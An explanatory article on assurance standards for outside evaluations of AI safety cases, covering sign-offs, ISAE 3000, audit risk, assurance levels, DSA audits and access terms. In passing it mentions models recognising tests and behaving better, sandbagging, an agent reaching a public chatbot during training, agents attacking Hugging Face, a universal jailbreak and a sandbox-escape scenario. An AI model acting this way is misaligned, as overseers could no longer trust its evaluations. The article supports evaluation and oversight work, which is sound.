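# Assurance standards for third-party evaluations of AI safety cases, and how evaluators' work is inspected

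## Safety cases, outside evaluators and what a sign-off asserts

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear power and aviation have long relied on such arguments, and AI developers have recently begun to write them for their most capable models. The company that writes a safety case usually wants to go ahead with the model, so developers increasingly ask outside organisations to examine the case and report whether it is sound. Assurance standards specify how much work these evaluators must do, what they may conclude from it and what record they must keep. Inspection is a later check by someone else that the evaluators did the work.

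### Claim, argument and evidence

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, "defensible" arguments. "Defensible" implies a reader who will challenge the argument, and who must be able to see its parts to do so.

Suppose a developer trains a model on a closed computing cluster and claims that the model cannot reach the live internet during training. The evidence consists of the cluster's network settings, a log of traffic at its boundary, and the results of red-teaming, in which people or other models attack the system to find its weak points. The developer's argument links this evidence to the claim. To reach the internet, the model would have to escape its sandbox (a software environment with restricted privileges), then the virtual machine around it, then the network perimeter. The red team attacked all of these barriers with models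 at least as capable as the one in training and never got through, and the log shows no outgoing traffic.

The evidence, the argument or the claim can be faulty even when the other two are sound. The network settings may be out of date, which is a fault in the evidence. The log may be accurate but miss one route out, which breaks the argument. Or the developer may word the claim too broadly. "The model is contained" would also cover messages to other AI agents on the same cluster, which the evidence doesn't address.

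OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists the barriers in this example for the company's own training runs, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break through them. The claim can also turn out false. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report drawing on TechCrunch, mentions an AI agent that gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task.

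### Why AI developers began writing them

For a model that is plainly too weak to do serious harm, a test result is nearly a safety case by itself. Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, the developer has to show that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. No single test can show that, so somebody has to argue from many partial results to a conclusion.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop (which includes training) or deploy. "Safe enough" here means that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. The paper describes a safety case as one way to give this explanation.

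By September 2026 OpenAI had gone further, writing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.) Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before. The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, put the post in the context of a series of security incidents, including the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. It also noted that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning,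 not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

Seven weeks later OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and from there to release. This is the company's own account of its procedure, and it is not evidence about the quality of any particular case. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman have since proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability threshold. They left open how anyone would enforce this. If permission to continue depends on a demonstration, someone has to judge that demonstration, and the company that needs the permission is poorly placed to do it.

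### Who answers for what

The developer builds the model and writes the safety case. It is responsible for the truth of the claims, the completeness of its disclosures, and the decision to go ahead. Approval by its internal reviewers, however strict they are, is still the developer's own approval. At OpenAI, these reviewers include a Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

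The evaluator is the outside organisation that examines the safety case and reports a conclusion on it. A sign-off is the evaluator's stated conclusion that the case, or a named claim in it, is supported. The evaluator is responsible for that conclusion and the work behind it, but not for the model, which it did not build and usually cannot prevent from being released. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that outside assessments add to the company's own evidence and inform deployment decisions, which the company still makes.

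The inspector examines the evaluator's work rather than the model. It checks whether the evaluator had grounds for what it signed, so it needs the evaluator's records much more than access to the system. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does this job in American financial auditing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that policymakers set up a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

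### Four services that people call evaluation

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies pledged, in a voluntary document unveiled with President Trump, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices (quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The phrase could cover at least four services, which do not all end in the same kind of statement.

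The most familiar kind of outside evaluation is testing a model. An outside team gives the model questions or tasks and measures the results, using its own methods or repeating the developer's. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, and let the biology and cybersecurity testers try the model both with and without its safeguards. It also asked specialists to work through their own biological scenarios on a version that refuses nothing, and to score how useful the help was. Such tests produce findings, such as how many tasks the model completed or how many hours testers took to get past a safeguard, but these do not yet amount to a sign-off. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure such results reveal much outside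 the test settings. A safety case usually makes a claim about the world beyond those settings, so somebody has to justify applying the results there.

An evaluator can also review the developer's methods without running any tests. OpenAI arranged this kind of review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. The company had retrained the model for harm to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few outside groups have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI gave assessors the details and results over several weeks and asked for recommendations. It changed the procedure in response and explained why it rejected some of the advice. Reviewers of this kind ask whether a test measures what the developer says it measures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report on practice among the forum's member AI companies,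 gives the example of questions about pathogens, which may measure knowledge of general microbiology more than the ability to make a weapon. The same report warns that a methods review cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test, so a reviewer can endorse the method but cannot confirm the developer's claim about the model.

Reviewing a whole safety case is a different service, which the Frontier Model Forum classes as "holistic review". The reviewer traces each claim through the argument to the evidence and looks for flaws in the reasoning. Common faults include treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, omitting results that do not fit, resting a conclusion on an unvalidated assumption, and underestimating what an attacker can do with simple techniques. This service most naturally ends in a sign-off because it assesses the claim that the developer wants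 to rely on. Reading the documents is seldom enough, however, because they describe the system as its designers intended it, and the system in operation may differ. A reviewer who intends to sign off therefore also needs test results, and will often have to produce some of them.

An audit of an organisation covers more than any one model. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which gives assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. They want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as software, because a component can pass when tested alone even if the company around it creates the risk. An audit can end in a sign-off on a safety case only if its scope names a claim from the case and the auditor tests that claim. Checking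 that a company follows its own safety policy is not enough, because it may follow the policy fully and still write a weak case for a particular model.

A tester would try to get out of the closed cluster. A methods reviewer would ask whether the red team's attacks resembled anything the model in training might attempt, and a reviewer of the safety case would check whether the traffic log covers every route. An auditor would find out which employees can change the network settings and how the rules are applied when a training run is late.

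The terms "evaluation" and "verification" do not establish which service a company has bought. Brundage and colleagues define "evaluation" as any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation that runs it, and "verification" as confirming whether a specific claim is true. A sign-off on a safety case involves both. In November 2026, OpenAI engaged four outside groups for several kinds of work. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which is a methods review. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, which is closer to providing extra staff than to checking the company. Apollo Research has the assignment nearest to a sign-off. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, in the newsletter thezvi, it will assess four claims,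 including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and that any reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. Apollo may find that a claim lacks support, in which case it could not sign off on that claim.

### An unsupported sign-off and a false claim

An evaluator who signs off asserts that the evidence supports the claim and, usually implicitly, that they obtained and examined enough evidence to justify that conclusion. Auditors call this sufficient appropriate evidence, meaning evidence that is plentiful, relevant and reliable enough for the stated level of assurance. If the evaluator signs off before having such evidence, the sign-off is unsupported, whether or not the claim is true. An unsupported sign-off is a fault in the evaluator's work and does not prove that the model is unsafe.

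The table applies the distinction to a sign-off on the closed cluster.

| | Evidence sufficient | Evidence not sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim true** | The evaluator tested the barriers, checked the log against every known route and signed, and the model indeed cannot get out. | The evaluator read a network diagram and signed, and the cluster happens to be sealed. |
| **Claim false** | The evaluator did all the work that the stated level of assurance required, but a route exists that none of it revealed. | The evaluator read a network diagram and signed, and the model can get out through a route that a basic test would have found. |

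Sufficient evidence can still support a false claim. Even what auditors call reasonable assurance is high confidence that stops short of certainty, and AI gives particular cause for caution. Evaluators told NPR they are concerned that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass. A careful evaluator could therefore collect many consistent results from a model that acts differently once it is in use. An accurate finding can also become misleading within days or weeks because of changes to the model or the software around it, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Neither kind of error by itself shows that the evaluator did poor work, but anyone still relying on the sign-off needs to know that the claim has failed.

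The true claim with too little evidence behind it causes more trouble in practice, because no failure exposes the weak evidence. The cluster stays sealed, the developer is satisfied, and the evaluator may come to think that a diagram is enough. People rely on a sign-off because they cannot examine the model themselves. This evaluator would have signed the same statement if the cluster had been open, so its signature gave them no information, even though the conclusion was correct. The next developer reviewed this way may have an open cluster, and the evaluator would sign off on that too.

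Incidents are therefore a poor guide to the quality of evaluators. An escape from the cluster would show that the claim was false, but not whether the evaluator had done everything the standard required. Years without an escape would not show that the evaluator had checked anything. Nor does a poor evaluation show that the cluster is insecure. A critic who discovers that an evaluator signed off on the basis of a diagram has removed only one reason to believe that the cluster is secure. Whether the model can get out must then be judged on the remaining evidence, and someone still has to run the tests.

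Anyone asked to rely on a sign-off needs to know how much evidence a conclusion of that strength requires, what the evaluator should do when it cannot get that evidence, and what should happen if it signs anyway. They also need to know how someone else, who saw neither the model nor the tests, would discover that the evidence was missing.

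## How much assurance a sign-off should require

Evaluators can sign a conclusion about a safety case after three weeks of work or after three years. Financial auditors fix a level of assurance before they start, which determines how much work they must do and how strongly they may word their conclusion. Researchers have proposed a similar scale for AI, though evaluators cannot yet reach its upper half.

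### Reasonable and limited assurance

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard for accountants from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), contains definitions that auditors can use for work on anything other than past financial accounts. Its examples of suitable subjects include a company's sustainability performance and its compliance with a law, and an evaluator could apply the same definitions to a safety case. People who are not accountants may also use the standard if they follow rules on ethics, independence and quality control at least as demanding as the accounting profession's own.

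Reasonable and limited assurance differ in how much engagement risk the evaluator accepts. Engagement risk is the risk that the evaluator reaches an inappropriate conclusion about a claim that is materially wrong (wrong by enough to matter to the people relying on it). For reasonable assurance, the evaluator reduces this risk to an acceptably low level and states an opinion in positive form. For limited assurance, the evaluator accepts a higher risk and may say only whether it noticed anything that gives it cause to believe the claim is wrong.

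A developer might claim that a model cannot reach the live internet from a closed training cluster. An evaluator giving reasonable assurance could write that, in its opinion, the claim is true, while one giving limited assurance could write only that it saw nothing to suggest the claim is false.

The two levels of assurance differ as much in the work they require as in their wording. For reasonable assurance, the evaluator must identify and assess the ways the claim could be wrong and design procedures to address them. It must also study the developer's own checks on the claim, confirm that they exist by doing more than asking staff, and test that they work if it plans to rely on them. For limited assurance, the evaluator identifies the areas where an error is likely and concentrates on those. It may rely more on interviews and broad comparisons of data, examine fewer items, and leave the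 developer's checks untested. At the cluster, limited assurance might involve asking engineers how the perimeter works, reading the network settings and looking at monthly traffic totals. For reasonable assurance, the evaluator would attack the barriers itself and examine the traffic log closely enough to notice a single unexpected connection.

If something suggests that the claim may be materially wrong, an evaluator giving limited assurance must keep working until it can conclude either that the problem probably doesn't make the claim materially wrong or that it does. The standard also requires the work to produce at least "meaningful" assurance, which the IAASB explains as likely to raise users' confidence by an amount "clearly more than inconsequential". Limited assurance ranges from that minimum to just below reasonable assurance, so two evaluators can issue the same limited-assurance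 sentence after very different amounts of work. The standard therefore requires them to summarise their procedures and to state that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable-assurance engagement would have given.

Where a subject has several aspects, the evaluator may give a separate conclusion on each in a single report, with reasonable assurance on some and limited assurance on others. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes an example. Such reports suit safety cases, which often combine claims about network equipment with claims about how a model will behave.

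### The audit risk model

The IAASB writes that an evaluator cannot ordinarily put a number on the level of assurance. Auditors nevertheless have an arithmetical model for planning their work, and it shows why the same tests can be enough at one company and too few at another. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010), an American auditing standard, defines its parts. Inherent risk is the susceptibility of a statement to material error before the company applies any checks. Control risk is the risk that the company's checks will not prevent or catch such an error in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures will miss it. The usual formula multiplies them:

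Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

*AS 1101* describes audit risk only as "a function" of these components. The model that multiplies them appears in an appendix to *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling, and splits detection risk into one factor for broad analytical tests and another for detailed tests. According to the appendix, the model is not a complete mathematical formula.

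Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, and puts inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%. Inherent risk times control risk is 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, and dividing the accepted audit risk by that gives 0.05 ÷ 0.40 = 0.125. The auditor's own procedures may therefore miss at most 12.5% of the errors that controls did not catch.

If 800 of 1,000 such claims are wrong before anyone checks them, and the company's checks catch and correct 400, the auditor receives 400 wrong claims. If the auditor misses 50 of these, that is 5% of the original 1,000. People who rely on the signature face a somewhat larger risk. If the auditor rejects the 350 errors it finds and approves every sound claim, 50 of the 650 claims it signs, or about 7.7%, are false.

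In a safety case, inherent risk would be the chance that a claim is false before anyone at the company has checked it. A broad claim about a new kind of model carries more of this risk than a narrow claim about a familiar one. Control risk would be the chance that the developer's reviewers and internal red teams miss a false claim. Detection risk would be the chance that the evaluator misses it too.

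The concept of control risk fits AI badly. In accounting, a control is a check on the figures, but in AI safety the word usually means a safeguard on the model. The claim about the closed cluster concerns the network perimeter, and an auditor would define the control as whatever procedure the developer has for noticing that this claim is wrong. The IAASB notes that control risk may be less useful when the statement being examined is about whether a control works or whether a physical condition exists. Much of a safety case consists of such statements.

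The numbers are also hard to obtain. Even in established fields, the IAASB treats these risks as matters of professional judgment, not precise measurement. But an auditor judging the chance of an error in a company's unpaid invoices can draw on experience of many similar accounts. AI safety cases are too new and too few to provide a comparable record, and a false claim about a catastrophic risk may never be discovered, so nobody can count how often such claims fail. Auditors also express tolerable error in money, but evaluators have no agreed equivalent for a model. Brundage and colleagues point out that the field hasn't even settled how large a change in capability should trigger a new audit.

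Control risk and detection risk can also be linked, because a model that recognises tests and behaves better during them can fool the developer and the evaluator in the same way. The detection risk in the formula applies only to errors that the developer has already missed. Suppose the evaluator's tests would miss 100 of the 800 wrong claims, or 12.5%, which seems to meet the target. If all 100 are among the 400 that the developer also missed, the detection risk in the formula is 25% and the audit risk is 10%, twice what the evaluator planned for.

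A 5% target may itself be too lax. *AS 2315* uses that figure to illustrate the risk for one assertion in a set of accounts. If evaluators accepted the same risk for each of twenty claims about catastrophic risk, they should expect to miss about one false claim.

The risk model is still useful only as a rule for planning. An auditor may set control risk below the maximum only with evidence that the controls are effective. An evaluator who has no such evidence about a developer's internal review should set control risk at 100%, and probably inherent risk too if the AI model is of a new kind. The evaluator's own tests may then miss no more than 5% of errors, instead of 12.5%. The number of tests this takes is a separate calculation.

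### Four levels proposed for AI

ISAE 3000 grades how sure an evaluator is of a conclusion. It has no separate grades for how much of the company the evaluator saw or whether the company could have deceived the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues include both in their AI Assurance Levels (AALs), summarised in the table.

| Level | Access | Reliance on the company's statements | Scope | Could the developer deceive the evaluator? |
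|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, "limited" | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Heavy | One system, usually over a few weeks | Yes |
| AAL-2, "moderate" | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of logs; unredacted safety cases; staff interviews | Moderate: documents guide the work, but the conclusions depend mainly on direct evidence | One or more systems and wider company practice, over months | Yes, by sustained concealment or sophisticated fraud |
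| AAL-3, "high" | Full access to all models, training data and safety-related internal communications | Low: the evaluator verifies every material part of the safety case | All company activities, over several years | Only by very sophisticated means, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, "very high" | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections as well | Minimal: the evaluator allows for active cheating | The whole company, continuously | Only by methods that expert designers had not foreseen |

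At AAL-1, evaluators run their own tests for dangerous capabilities and do limited red-teaming. They can find abilities that show up under standard methods, as well as glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They will miss abilities that take sophisticated effort to draw out, and anything the company hides. The paper's sample conclusion is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This is worded negatively, as limited-assurance conclusions are under ISAE 3000. Under some standards in other fields, an engagement this light would not qualify as an audit.

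An AAL-2 team repeats a sample of the developer's own tests to check whether the developer ran them as described. It can examine the model without its safeguards, and it looks for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. It also confirms that the model it examined is the one the company has deployed. It can catch negligence and the selective reporting of favourable results. However, it has to assume that the areas it sampled are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving it, so it could miss a secret training run.

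AAL-3 covers everything the company does. Auditors follow training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as they happen, and they use compute accounting (tracking where the company's computing power goes) to look for undisclosed runs. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. Unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques could also remain, because even full access to a company does not reveal a flaw that nobody in the field understands.

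AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties. Several teams with no shared dependencies check the company independently, inspect its facilities without warning and destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering. Insiders can earn bounties for reporting unaccounted-for computing power. The paper suggests that this level might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

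Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. "Leading" could mean, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They prescribe nothing beyond this. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible, but thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, from about $1 million for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

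The levels are an untested design, and several of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, among them METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The design still shows that an evaluator's access is separate from its confidence, a distinction that ISAE 3000's two levels leave implicit. An evaluator with AAL-1 access might reach reasonable assurance on a narrow claim, such as that a filter blocks a given list of requests, while one with AAL-3 access might fail to reach it on a broad claim, such as that the model will never help anyone cause mass harm. Calling AAL-1 "limited assurance" hides this distinction, so a sign-off should state separately how sure the evaluator is and how much it saw.

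### A law that fixes the level

The European Union already requires a "reasonable level of assurance" in audits of very large online platforms and search engines, including Facebook, TikTok and X. The Digital Services Act (DSA) obliges their providers to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether they comply with it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the required level of assurance, which it defines as "high but not absolute" and as dependent on sufficient and appropriate evidence. The Commission explained that it wanted the highest level of rigour and depth.

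The regulation legally requires auditors to apply the audit risk model. For each obligation, the auditor must analyse inherent, control and detection risk before choosing its procedures. It must test the platform's internal controls, as well as any algorithmic systems where it has reasonable doubts about compliance. The conclusion on each obligation is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and a single negative makes the overall opinion negative. The rules do not offer limited assurance as an alternative, and an auditor who cannot reach the required level must explain why. The rules already cover language models to some extent, since the preamble discusses how to audit the applications that platforms build on them, such as chat functions.

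Nineteen providers published their first DSA audit reports at the end of 2024. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reviews most of them and finds them disappointing. For Facebook, the accounting firm EY gave no conclusion on fourteen provisions. EY said it could not obtain enough evidence because the Commission was investigating the platform and might hold contrary evidence. Yet EY also reported that Facebook had cooperated fully and had not limited its work. KPMG skipped six provisions for TikTok. The gaps in both audits included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, the part of the DSA closest to a safety case.

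Holznagel also found little support for many of the conclusions that the auditors did give. EY, which had agreed in its contract not to offer legal interpretation, often copied the text of the law as its criterion and added Facebook's own definitions of vague terms. For one test, EY mentions inspecting a single submission through Facebook's reporting form. In its YouTube report, under "inherent limitations", EY declined to give any assurance on the design, operation and monitoring of the algorithmic systems. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements elsewhere. A reader who knew only that the law requires reasonable assurance would not expect the audit to leave out the recommendation algorithm.

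Other reviewers reach similar conclusions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* criticises the first assessments and audits for lacking detail about data, metrics and methods. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares audits of eight platforms on the duty to let influencers label paid content. All eight platforms passed, although their auditors interpreted the duty differently and applied different degrees of rigour.

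However, nearly all the first-year reports contained negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, so the audits were not a formality. For the following year, KPMG, which performs these audits, counted the most negative results in content moderation, particularly in complaint handling and measures against misuse. Auditors can check such duties against procedures and records, but they were much less willing to draw conclusions about how an algorithm affects the public.

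Their caution was also avoidable. FTI Consulting, X's auditor, examined the risk-assessment duties while the Commission was investigating them, and reported seeing no evidence of robust and effective assessments. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X then replaced FTI with another firm, BDO. The stated aim of the next audit report X published (2025) is also reasonable assurance.

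The comparison with AI is imperfect, because DSA auditors assess legal duties, while a safety case makes claims about what a system can do. But a rule requiring reasonable assurance for safety cases would have the same weakness. Unless someone also specifies what counts as passing and what the auditor must test, audit firms can formally meet the requirement while withholding their opinion on the part that matters most.

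### Whether reasonable assurance is attainable for AI

The main objection to demanding reasonable assurance from AI evaluators is that nobody knows how to provide it for catastrophic risks. A positive conclusion requires an acceptably low risk of error, which for a catastrophe means very low. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a failure to find one may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Models that recognise tests make the problem worse. On this view, if reasonable assurance were required, evaluators would either not sign or sign in positive form and give the developer a confidence that the evidence does not support.

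An evaluator can do useful work at a lower level of assurance if it states the level openly. ISAE 3000 provides for this, and Brundage and colleagues make the same argument for AAL-1, which they regard as meaningful evidence compared with self-assessment alone. A three-week evaluation is worthwhile if it finds a glaring failure, and even if it finds nothing, people learn that the most obvious problems did not turn up.

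The auditing standard, ISAE 3000, supports the reply only in part. Limited assurance allows the evaluator to do less work, but the suitability of the criteria does not depend on the level of assurance. If questions about microbiology do not measure the ability to make a weapon, asking fewer of them and signing in the negative form will not help. Where no suitable criteria exist, the evaluator can still report its findings without a conclusion. Accountants offer such a service, called agreed-upon procedures, and do not class it as assurance.

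The IAASB also writes that the consequences of a wrong conclusion may be so great that only reasonable assurance is meaningful to users. Catastrophic risk looks like the clearest case. A statement that nothing came to the evaluator's attention is of little help to a regulator deciding whether to allow a model that might help to cause a pandemic, especially if the evaluator had only three weeks. An honest report states its level of assurance openly, but doing so does not make the evidence adequate for that decision.

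The objection goes too far in treating a safety case as one claim, because evaluators can plausibly reach reasonable assurance on parts of it today. They can check whether the developer ran the tests it reports, whether it deployed the model it tested, and whether a cluster's settings block every known route to the internet. In the sample conclusion that Brundage and colleagues give for AAL-2, for example, the auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure. ISAE 3000 permits an engagement on a single aspect of a subject when suitable criteria exist only for that aspect, though the report may then need to make clear that it does not cover the whole subject.

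The objection therefore rules out a positive sign-off on the claim that a highly capable model poses no unacceptable catastrophic risk, but not on many of the claims beneath it. Limited assurance is useful where a suitable test exists, the evaluator has done only part of the possible work, and a mistake would be tolerable. The danger is that a developer will collect reasonable assurance on a dozen checkable claims and present it as assurance on the whole safety case. Those claims cannot make up for an unsupported one that the case also depends on, such as the claim that the model doesn't hide its abilities during tests.

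### Choosing a level

According to ISAE 3000, the worse it would be for users to receive a wrong conclusion, the more assurance they need. Brundage and colleagues also consider the cost of the audit and the strength of the company's incentive to cut corners. Neither source gives a rule for applying these factors to safety cases, but the developer, the evaluator and the people who will rely on the result could work through them as follows before the evaluation begins.

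1. Divide the safety case into claims, and write down the worst realistic outcome if each one is false. Start at limited assurance if the harm would be minor and local, and at reasonable assurance if many people could die. For harms in between, the next two steps decide.
2. Ask whether the developer could reverse its decision before serious harm occurred. It can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall model weights that the public has downloaded. If it could not reverse the decision in time, require reasonable assurance.
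3. Find out who will act on the sign-off and what else they know. A board that has its own test results may need only limited assurance as an additional check. Insurers, regulators or members of the public with no other evidence need reasonable assurance.
4. Work out how far the claim depends on the developer's honesty, and choose the AAL accordingly. If a hidden training run would make the claim false, neither AAL-1 nor AAL-2 can support reasonable assurance on it, however many tests the evaluator runs.
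5. Check that suitable criteria exist and that the evaluator can expect to obtain the evidence. If not, keep the required level and change something else. The developer can narrow the claim, or restrict the release so that it can reverse it. Otherwise the evaluator should report findings without a conclusion, and whoever decides to go ahead will know that the claim lacks the assurance its consequences call for.
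6. Put the level and the reasons for it in the written agreement. ISAE 3000 forbids the evaluator to accept a change of terms without reasonable justification, or to disregard evidence it obtained before the change. This makes it harder to lower the level quietly once the results disappoint.

Suppose the model being trained in the closed cluster is capable of serious cyberattacks. The harm from an escape could be grave, the developer could stop the training run but not undo an attack, and its safety committee would rely heavily on the sign-off. The claim that the model cannot reach the internet therefore needs reasonable assurance, which an evaluator with enough access to the network may be able to provide. The developer may also want to claim that the model would not try to leave even if it could. The consequences are as serious, but evaluators have no settled way to test this, so they should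 report what they observed without signing off on the claim.

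## Settling independence, access and publication before the work starts

An evaluator can insist on terms most easily before it accepts the work. The agreement that sets the level of assurance should therefore also settle who pays, who chooses the questions, what the evaluator may see and for how long, and what it may publish. If the developer refuses one of these terms, the refusal may create a scope limitation, which is anything that keeps the evaluator from evidence it needs. Scope limitations are harder to remove later, when the developer has a release date to meet and the evaluator has used much of its time.

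### What each refusal costs

Money can distort an evaluation even when the developer hides nothing. An evaluator has a reason to stop testing early if its fee depends on a favourable result, or if it owns shares in the developer that could lose value if it refused to sign. Readers can't see that the evidence further testing would have found is missing. Disclosing the conflict warns them but doesn't supply that evidence.

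METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of frontier models, accepts no compensation for this work. It does accept free access and tokens (the units in which developers meter use of a model), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It therefore still depends on the developers, any of which could withdraw access after an unwelcome report. An evaluator that might one day sell itself to the developer also has a conflict of interest, even if it owns no shares. Goodfire is one of the four groups that OpenAI engaged in November 2026. According to a news report that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, which counts in Goodfire's favour.

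Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropic money is too scarce and unpredictable. Pooling the money would make an evaluator's payment less dependent on any one verdict. However, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers, would start the fund. The fund alone also would not change who picks the evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which experts see as a threat to independence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story.

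A developer that chooses the questions can keep an evaluator away from a weak claim while being entirely open about the strong ones. OpenAI's November agreement with METR limits the first phase to the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can revise its searches and experiments as it learns more, but it can't follow an unexpected lead into another run. If a smaller run went worse, METR would have no evidence of it, so its conclusion should name the run it examined.

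Evaluators get access to particular checkpoints, which are copies of the model that a developer saves during training. They most need the version that the public will use, with its safeguards in place. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. AISI's evidence therefore covered an earlier configuration, and the public had to rely on OpenAI's statements about the released one.

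The evaluator also needs a version of the model without safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered, and an attacker may find a way round the refusal. ARC, the non-profit where METR began, made a similar point about GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes ARC as saying that a reliable judgement would require experiments on the final version, and that ARC would need to fine-tune (further train) the model itself. METR added that it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access with any developer.

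Training records show what the developer rewarded, which may not be evident from the finished model. They include the training data, the rewards and the reasoning traces, which are the text a model writes while working through a task. Much of the evidence METR (2025) listed for Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report consisted of test results, observations of deployed models and descriptions of safeguards. An evaluator can use such material to assess whether the results support the claim, but cannot check whether training taught the model to do well on those tests in particular without the training records.

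Talking to staff gives evaluators leads. An engineer may mention a test that the team abandoned or an alarm that everyone ignores, which an evaluator might not think to look for in the documents. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An evaluator who cannot speak to employees may never learn that a relevant record exists, and so never ask for it.

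An evaluator on a short schedule may miss hidden abilities, which take longer to find, and will have no time to repeat a test after the developer fixes a fault. The agreement should reserve days for retesting, since developers usually change something when they get bad news before a release.

If the developer refuses the evaluator the right to publish, the people relying on the safety case won't see the evaluator's evidence, even if the evaluator can collect all it wants. METR (2026) published a review that disagreed with part of an Anthropic risk report. If Anthropic had held a veto and used it, readers of the risk report would have seen only the company's side.

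### AEF-1, a standard by evaluators for evaluators

Evaluators have begun to write such terms into a common standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1. The forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists speakers at its launch from METR, RAND, SecureBio and Transluce, among others. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, helped to write AEF-1 and has published its own practices under five of the standard's headings.

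The first heading is sufficient access and resources. Before release, SecureBio tests snapshots of a model that are as close as possible to the version the developer will deploy, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also requests snapshots without safety filters or safety training. Its report states which configurations it had for each evaluation, and whether its access was too limited to judge any relevant capability or safeguard. SecureBio can only request this access, so if the developer refuses, readers learn of the gap but still lack the evidence.

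SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes takes no money, and it discloses which. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it does not let developers have organisational or financial control over its work. METR is stricter and refuses all compensation for risk assessments.

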